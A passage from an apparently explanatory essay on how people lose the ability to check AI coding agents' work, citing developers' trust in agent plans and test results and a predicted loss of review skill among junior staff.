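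Evidence is thinner for the later steps, in which people lose the ability to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code that passed its tests was correct. Such shortcuts save time and may often be sensible. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a longer-term loss of this ability, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, and AI is taking over the tasks they learn on. Developers told Newman and colleagues that reviewing felt less like mentoring, which fits that prediction, but a survey of how work feels can't show whether future reviewers will catch fewer faults.
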